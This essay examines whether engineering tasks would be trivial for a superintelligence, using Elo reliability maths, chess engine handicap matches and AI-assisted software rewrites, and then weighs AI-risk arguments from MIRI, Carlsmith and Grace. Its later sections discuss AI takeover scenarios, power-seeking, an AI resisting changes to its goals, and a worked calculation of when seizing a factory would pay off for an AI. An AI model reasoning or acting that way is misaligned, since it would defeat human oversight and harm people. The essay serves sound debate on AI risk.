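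Human engineers make many errors, but their engines still run for years because colleagues review their drawings and test stands expose weak parts. A superintelligence would therefore not need an enormous lead in raw ability to match a human team's reliability. But if its lead were large enough to make most of these reviews and tests unnecessary, it could finish much sooner.

These calculations depend on several assumptions, and changing them can move the results a long way in either direction:

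- **All steps are equally hard.** If 990 steps had a 99.99% chance of success but the other ten had only 91%, the chance of finishing would drop from 90% to about 35%.
- **Errors are independent.** At 99.9% per step, an agent makes one error per project on average. If one misunderstanding always caused ten errors together, about 90% of projects would contain no errors at all, compared with 37% in the table.
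- **Every step has to succeed.** A slightly overweight bracket does not ruin an engine, so real projects tolerate some errors.
- **One number describes ability.** An agent with uneven abilities has a different lead on each kind of step.
- **The formula holds for very large leads.** At 1,600 points an agent fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so confirming the figure would take tens of thousands of trials.

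The table is best read as a guide to how quickly reliability changes, and not as a forecast for a particular project.

### Chess as a measured gap

Chess has the best-measured gap between people and machines. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen leads the human players in December 2026 with 2804 points, 12 ahead of both Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. CCRL, a group of volunteers who play chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Stockfish's lead would be 846 points, and Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 66 and lose the rest.

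The ratings of chess programs and people are not really on the same scale. A rating compares a player only with others in the same pool, and these programs play one another instead of people. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the previous version of Stockfish 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, though both lists cover games with shuffled starting positions. With the higher figure, Carlsen would draw only about one game in 830 against it. The tester also has to choose a number to fix the scale. Pohl (2026), who runs a separate list, fixes one version of Stockfish at 3854 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks programs this strong have no realistic human rating.

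The gap is still growing. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 19, released in September, was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. A 44-point lead gives an expected score of about 56%.

By the four tests of triviality, matching the human champion is now close to trivial for Stockfish, which can do it reliably within seconds on cheap hardware without learning anything new. Playing perfect chess is not trivial for it, since new versions can still improve. Similarly, a superintelligent system could find it trivial to improve a car engine slightly but not to design one close to the physical limit.

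### How much material cancels the lead

Handicap matches compare programs with people directly. The stronger side gives "odds", meaning it starts without one or more pieces. Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela is rated 4080 on the list where Stockfish is rated 4093. Volunteers have trained versions of it for handicap games.

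*fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports an 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had more time to think, did much better; *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives the score with one game left. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on his home computers, describes three matches against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers a slow-chess event with prize money, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a public challenge at fast chess.

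| Leela started without | Opponent | Thinking time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Benjamin | Classical (slow) | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drew the match |
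| A rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the opponent lacked a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Only Xiong won the last of these challenges, after losing more games than he won on his first day. In the first 300 games, at slightly faster speeds, Leela scored more than 86% against mostly international masters, the rank below grandmaster.

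People need a much smaller head start when they have plenty of time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from the Jerusalem games that, in classical chess, a player rated about 2400 would be even with the program if given an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would be even if given an extra knight. If ratings work normally in such games, Carlsen would score about 76% with an extra knight, so removing one of the program's sixteen pieces would more than cancel its lead over the best human player.

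The effect of thinking time is large enough to measure. At rook odds in blitz, Leela scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and performed like a player rated 2909. In Jerusalem, at the same odds, it performed like one rated 2321. Over 40 moves, the Jerusalem players had about 25 times as long to think as the blitz players, while Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. The extra time was worth about 600 points to the humans. (The two groups of opponents were very different, so the figure is rough.)

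Second Thoughts once wrote that a computer could not beat the human champion if it had to give up its queen. This is probably still true of slow games, but Nakamura's drawn bullet match suggests it may not be true of the fastest ones.

A large head start also did not make winning easy. In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela after starting a rook ahead had an accuracy of at least 97%. This measure compares a player's moves with those of a strong program. Some players reached 90–92% and lost. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close. Similarly, in the 1,000-step task, an agent that is right nearly every time can still fail.

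Intelligence can probably make up for missing resources less well in engineering than in chess. Leela recovers from a lost rook partly by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. An engine designer has no opponent whose mistakes could make up for a missing test stand or missing data on how an alloy cracks.

### Software that became cheap to rewrite

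The gap in time and cost has become large for some software engineering work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines of the original a day.

GitHub's project was larger and slower. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team one or two years.

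If that estimate is right, GitHub finished between three and seven times as fast. The saving in money was probably larger. Ten engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million to $4 million over that period, 17 to 33 times the AI bill. The team size and the cost per engineer are invented. The comparison also leaves out the pay of the people who worked on the actual project, so the true saving would be smaller.

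Neither project was trivial. Eleven days is quick for half a million lines, but it isn't instant, and both projects needed an engineer's attention throughout. Yet a system does not have to be thousands of times better than people at a task to change what companies attempt. Managers used to avoid large rewrites, and a fairly modest gap made one affordable. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, a $120,000 AI bill would fall below $120 in five years, leaving the engineer's salary as almost the whole cost.

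Rewriting software is an unusually favourable case. The old program shows what the new one should do, so a computer can give both the same input and compare the results. Many such tests take seconds and cost almost nothing. When one fails, the AI can correct the code and try again without breaking anything. Such checks can raise 99% to 99.99%, although they cannot find errors in situations nobody thought to test.

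The closest equivalent in engine-making would be converting the drawings of an existing engine to a new file format. No existing engine behaves exactly as a better one should. Designing a better engine would be more like writing a program that has to do something no program has done before, and whose worst faults appear only after several years of use.

### The gap needed to design an engine

The gap might not have to be very large for a system to design a slightly better version of a familiar engine. Engineers can use simulators to compare similar engines fairly well, and they know the usual ways parts fail. If a design involved 1,000 steps and these checks caught 99% of the errors, a system that got each step right 99% of the time would have about a 90% chance of getting the whole design right. It could also run the simulations again if the finished design performed badly.

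Making the design quick requires a larger gap. To finish the 24 months of thinking in the 48-month example in a day, a system would have to work about 730 times as fast as the engineers. GitHub's factor of three to seven is far too small, but Stockfish's estimated factor of 1,000 is large enough, so a gap of the necessary size already exists in one narrow activity. A superintelligence would need a similar advantage across fluid dynamics, materials and everything else that goes into an engine, though it could get part of it by dividing the design among copies of itself. The simulations would also have to run fast enough to keep up.

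A radically new engine is harder to design because the checks are less reliable. If the simulator caught only half of the errors, a system with a 99% success rate would get 99.5% of steps right after corrections, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error would be less than 1%. To have a good chance of success, the system would need to make far fewer errors in the first place.

For some steps, no lead would be large enough. The Elo formula implies that success approaches 100% as ability grows, but this is wrong when the available data do not determine the answer. A simple correction is

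chance of success = *u* / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where *u* is the highest success rate that anybody could achieve with the existing data. If ten steps depend on measurements that nobody has made, and *u* is 90% for each, the chance of getting all ten right can never exceed 35%, whatever the value of D. The designer can raise *u* by running experiments, or avoid the steps by choosing a more familiar design.

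### The gap needed to produce one

For the finished product, the system's speed and number of copies matter much less, because neither shortens a 125-day durability test. Better predictions of wear could shorten the test, but a task that takes even two weeks of testing isn't trivial. The system would have to do without long physical tests altogether, which might be possible only for a familiar engine.

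Mass production also needs far greater reliability than design, because a design has to be right only once, while a factory has to repeat its steps for every engine. If each engine took 1,000 steps and each step succeeded 99.99% of the time, about one engine in ten would have a fault. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would require each step to fail only once in a million times, which corresponds to a lead of 2,400 points.

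Car factories get such results by using machines that make the same cut thousands of times and gauges that reject parts of the wrong size, not by employing people with a lead that large over their tasks. A superintelligence could produce good engines without much effort if it had such a factory. Otherwise, it would first have to buy, hire or build one, and a larger lead in intelligence would shorten only some of that work.

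## What the risk argument needs from the claim

In the second part of his 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban took three kinds of superintelligent system from Bostrom and gave each a job involving cars. An "oracle" explains how to manufacture a more efficient engine. A "genie" builds one with a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds objects from molecules, and then waits for its next order. A "sovereign" has to invent a better form of private transport and decides for itself how. Urban wrote that all three jobs would seem as simple to a superintelligence as picking up a fallen pencil and putting it back on the table seems to a person.

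Urban made the comparison in a part of the essay about how good the future could be, not to argue that AI is dangerous. He thought the outcome would depend on who or what controlled a superintelligence's power, and on their motives. For example, his oracle and sovereign might be equally good engineers, but the oracle only answers questions, while the sovereign acts without anyone approving each step.

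### How the claim enters arguments about catastrophe

An argument that superintelligence risks catastrophe can use the triviality claim in two places. If hard engineering is trivial to a system, overcoming human resistance may be trivial too. And if the system can easily make whatever it needs, it may have no further use for human workers.

MIRI's *The Problem* makes both points but assumes less than triviality. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking a week. It expects this nation to win a conflict because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against one from the eleventh century.

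MIRI accepts that slow tests would keep the nation from developing technology 10,000 times as fast as people do. It expects the scientists to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests cost so much. During a 125-day engine durability test, the scientists could do more than 3,400 years of thinking.

On labour, MIRI answers an objection based on the economic law of comparative advantage, which implies that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this breaks down when the stronger side would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. Its example is horses, which people replaced once they had cars. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a worker produces goods worth 10 units a day to the system, but machines could produce 50 units with the land and energy that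 support the worker. The system would then lose 40 units a day by keeping the worker. The argument about labour therefore depends more on cheap robots and factories than on design ability. A system that found engine design trivial but needed people to cast the metal would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assumes even less about ability. His argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It has six steps:

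1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that only appear safe.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

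Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

The size of the capability gap matters most at step 5, but even there Carlsmith does not assume that the systems find everything easy. He distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable" and thinks success would depend on the opposition's strength as well as the systems' ability. A system could beat the best individual engineer and still lose to a large organisation with good tools, including AI that people control.

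### Opponents who respond

Working against people differs from designing an engine because people can respond. If they discover that an AI is working against them, they can change their plans, ask others for help and act before the system is ready. They would also start with nearly all the factories, money and legal authority.

People can also improve. Suppose a system gains 800 Elo points at engineering. The engine is as hard to design as before, so the system's chance of success at a step it used to get right half the time rises to 99%. Suppose it also gains 800 points in contests with people who were its equals, but they gain 600 by using AI tools. Its lead is then only 200 points, which gives an expected score of 76%.

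Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about art. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. She expects tools to help people least when a situation changes too quickly for them to stop and use one. Some tools may also be impossible to build without building an AI that pursues its own goals.

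MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will at some point make better moves than people. MIRI adds that resisting a superintelligence would be harder than playing chess against one, because nobody could list all the moves open to it. That is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of defences. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with far more resources than the AI. In slow chess, giving the best human player an extra knight would probably more than cancel the advantage of the chess engine Leela.

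MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argues that animals respond to people too, yet people usually get their way. Human power has important limits, but people still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, so an AI would not have to be "magical or all-powerful" to have a similar advantage over people.

MIRI is right that being able to respond does not make an opponent safe. But the more intelligent species does not always gain control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to them. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats. Carlsmith's main objection to comparing humans facing AI with chimpanzees facing humans is that chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can decide a great deal about how they build AI and how much power they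 give it.

### Whether danger requires triviality

A project can be hard for a system and still succeed before anyone stops it. If a hostile system needs six months of difficult work and people need a year to notice and respond, the system finishes first. If people need only a day, a project that takes the system a week may fail. The danger therefore depends on how the system compares with the people and machines that oppose it, rather than on whether the task is trivial relative to the system's own resources.

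Grace doubts that a system slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person would gain much control. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and the ability to trade with them. Someone twice as clever as Bob would have a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good. An AI might not get even that larger share, since it might have no pay, property or legal rights.

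Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace concludes that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to match such a project is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

She also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is weaker evidence because salaries measure what employers will pay for intelligence, which may be very different from what a system could achieve by using its intelligence for its own ends.

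Many copies of a system could together do what one could not, without any copy being cleverer than a good human scientist. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, published an article sceptical of superintelligence, and one reader replied that language models already seem to work hundreds of times faster than people. The reader imagined millions of copies sharing one goal. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people, a thousand times the staff of the Manhattan Project. However, most of the project's staff built and ran its plants, and extra thinking would not replace them.

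Lee made a similar point about rockets, which somebody has to build and test no matter how quickly AI designs them. Another reader answered that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without several collapsing first. This reader added that a dangerous AI could still need some tests, as long as it could finish them before people could react.

Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. She thinks all AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity already knows.

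A small lead could also be enough if a dangerous discovery depended on a single insight. In Grace's example from mathematics, several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Adding more mathematicians does not help, so the first AI to solve a level 10 problem has overtaken all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best person. Engines, by contrast, depend on many separate pieces of work. Nobody knows whether any catastrophic technology depends on a single insight.

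Carlsmith describes a slower way for people to lose control, in which the systems don't have to win a fight at the start. He imagines scientists creating chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Many people would use them despite the risks, and anyone who refused would fall behind. The chimpanzees would gain influence because they were useful. In the same way, people might come to rely on AI systems for most scientific and economic growth. If nearly all the most capable systems were also seeking power, Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be "tenuous".

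No system in this scenario has to find engineering trivial. A car company would use an AI that took six months to design an engine if its own engineers needed two years. A sudden takeover by a single system would require a much larger lead, because the system would have to make or obtain everything it needed before others could respond.

Grace's last objection is that a similar argument would show that companies are about to destroy humanity. Companies pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, but people mostly keep them under control. Carlsmith answers that companies are made of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. A company run entirely by AI would have neither restraint. This is a good answer, but it means the danger comes from the systems' goals and how little people can restrain them, as well as from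 how capable they are.

### Feats that look like magic

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* accepts the common sceptical point that intelligence is not magic, since no mind can break the laws of physics, but argues that even humans can do things that seem impossible to other people. Trevor Rainbolt can name the country in a photograph after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, and got the number of windows right. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender.

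Commenters objected that these feats show long practice at one skill, not high general intelligence. Some are not very useful, since a camera can record a skyline. The essay also mentions the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, whose cartel kept operating while he was in prison. But a commenter noted that his brother was running it, and another suspected that Guzmán's money and connections mattered more than his intelligence.

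The best reply in the discussion is that a single AI might have all these skills and use them in many places at once. Language models can already give detailed answers on more subjects than any person can. That makes surprising feats likely, but people might still be able to stop a system that surprises them.

In its reply to Chollet, MIRI observed that to people in 1517, the civilisation of 2017 would have seemed to have "magic". Human brains hardly changed in those 500 years, so a superintelligence could also astonish people even if they were capable of understanding how it thinks.

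### A system without harmful goals

Finding engine design trivial would not by itself make a system dangerous. Stockfish can beat the world chess champion almost trivially, yet it is harmless. A program that designed an excellent engine and then stopped could be just as harmless.

People who warn about AI usually expect it to be indifferent to humans rather than hateful, like the builders in Yudkowsky's picture of the ant heap. Its goal might also be only slightly wrong. *AI’s goals may not match ours* gives the example of someone who writes a page about what makes a good car, forgets to mention noise, and gets a great car that is deafeningly loud.

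A buyer using an ordinary design program would hear the first prototype and correct the instructions. MIRI worries that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from changing the system, because a changed system is less likely to achieve that goal. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* makes the related argument that something that aims for the wrong outcome is much more dangerous than something that does accidental damage. Carlsmith's example of accidental damage is nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

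Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, told Urban that most AI programs of the time did not pursue goals. Apple's Siri, for example, seemed to follow a long list of rules. But he expected goals to become more important as systems became more independent. An operator gives a military drone a destination because nobody could write instructions for every combination of route and wind. His description of most AI is out of date now that companies sell agents that carry out whole projects, but the drone example helps explain why companies wanted agents.

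Having a goal does not automatically give a system a reason to seize power. Grace points out that taking over the universe is so expensive and difficult that it would be a ridiculous way to pursue nearly all of her own goals, such as finding romance. A system might also care only about the near future, or behave as though it had a goal in familiar situations without looking for new ways to achieve it.

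The triviality claim matters here because it affects how much an AI risks by trying to seize power. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of meeting its engine target by ordinary work, and would have a 95% chance if it controlled the whole factory. If a failed attempt to seize the factory would leave it with no chance, trying makes sense only if the attempt is more than about 95% likely to succeed (0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947). If seizing the factory were trivial, the AI would no longer have this reason to hold back. This calculation assumes that the AI cares only about the target. An AI that also cared enough about obeying the law would not try, however likely it was to succeed.

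A system without harmful goals can still serve someone who has them. An obedient oracle might help a dictator as readily as it helped a car company, which is why Urban asked who would control the system as well as what goals it would have.

### Whether the comparison itself misleads

In his talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski says it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a property of individual minds. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. This is a strong objection to the idea that a brilliant mind could make an engine from nothing, but it has less force against a system that can buy parts and hire people. Grace also thinks human power is mostly collective, but still considers AI catastrophe a reasonable concern.

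Cegłowski also doubts that great intelligence brings great ambition. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who spent his time lying around and playing World of Warcraft. This example shows that a very intelligent person can lack ambition, but a company would not keep paying for an AI that behaved that way. Developers deliberately train systems to finish difficult tasks.

He defended his example of Stephen Hawking and the cat by saying that an AI would also begin without a body and would have to persuade people to act for it. That was a reasonable expectation in 2016. Since then, people have given AI agents direct control of software, and researchers have let them operate robots, though the agents often do so clumsily.

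Part of Cegłowski's case is about when to distrust an argument, rather than about machines. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) describes him as doubly sceptical of the extreme-sounding claims and policies that the usual assumptions seem to lead to. He compares believers to visitors in robes who offer a seemingly flawless argument that a UFO is coming. An outsider can reasonably distrust them without finding the mistake. This is a good reason to be cautious about an argument built on illustrations such as the pencil, but it isn't evidence of how capable a machine could become.

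Lee thinks people exaggerate how much a superintelligence could achieve through persuasion. People are easiest to persuade when they know and trust the speaker, and face-to-face conversation works better than text. An AI would start with no friends and could not meet anyone in person. It would also struggle to collect the tacit knowledge scattered across a company's employees. These are real obstacles for an unknown system approaching strangers, but they would matter less for a system that a company had used for years and trusted with its work.

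Lee expects AI to produce a "pluralistic and competitive economy", not a single system that rules the world. Carlsmith's argument allows for such an economy. No single person or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees still have very little power in it. Competition among many AI systems would protect people only if people kept control of enough of the powerful ones.
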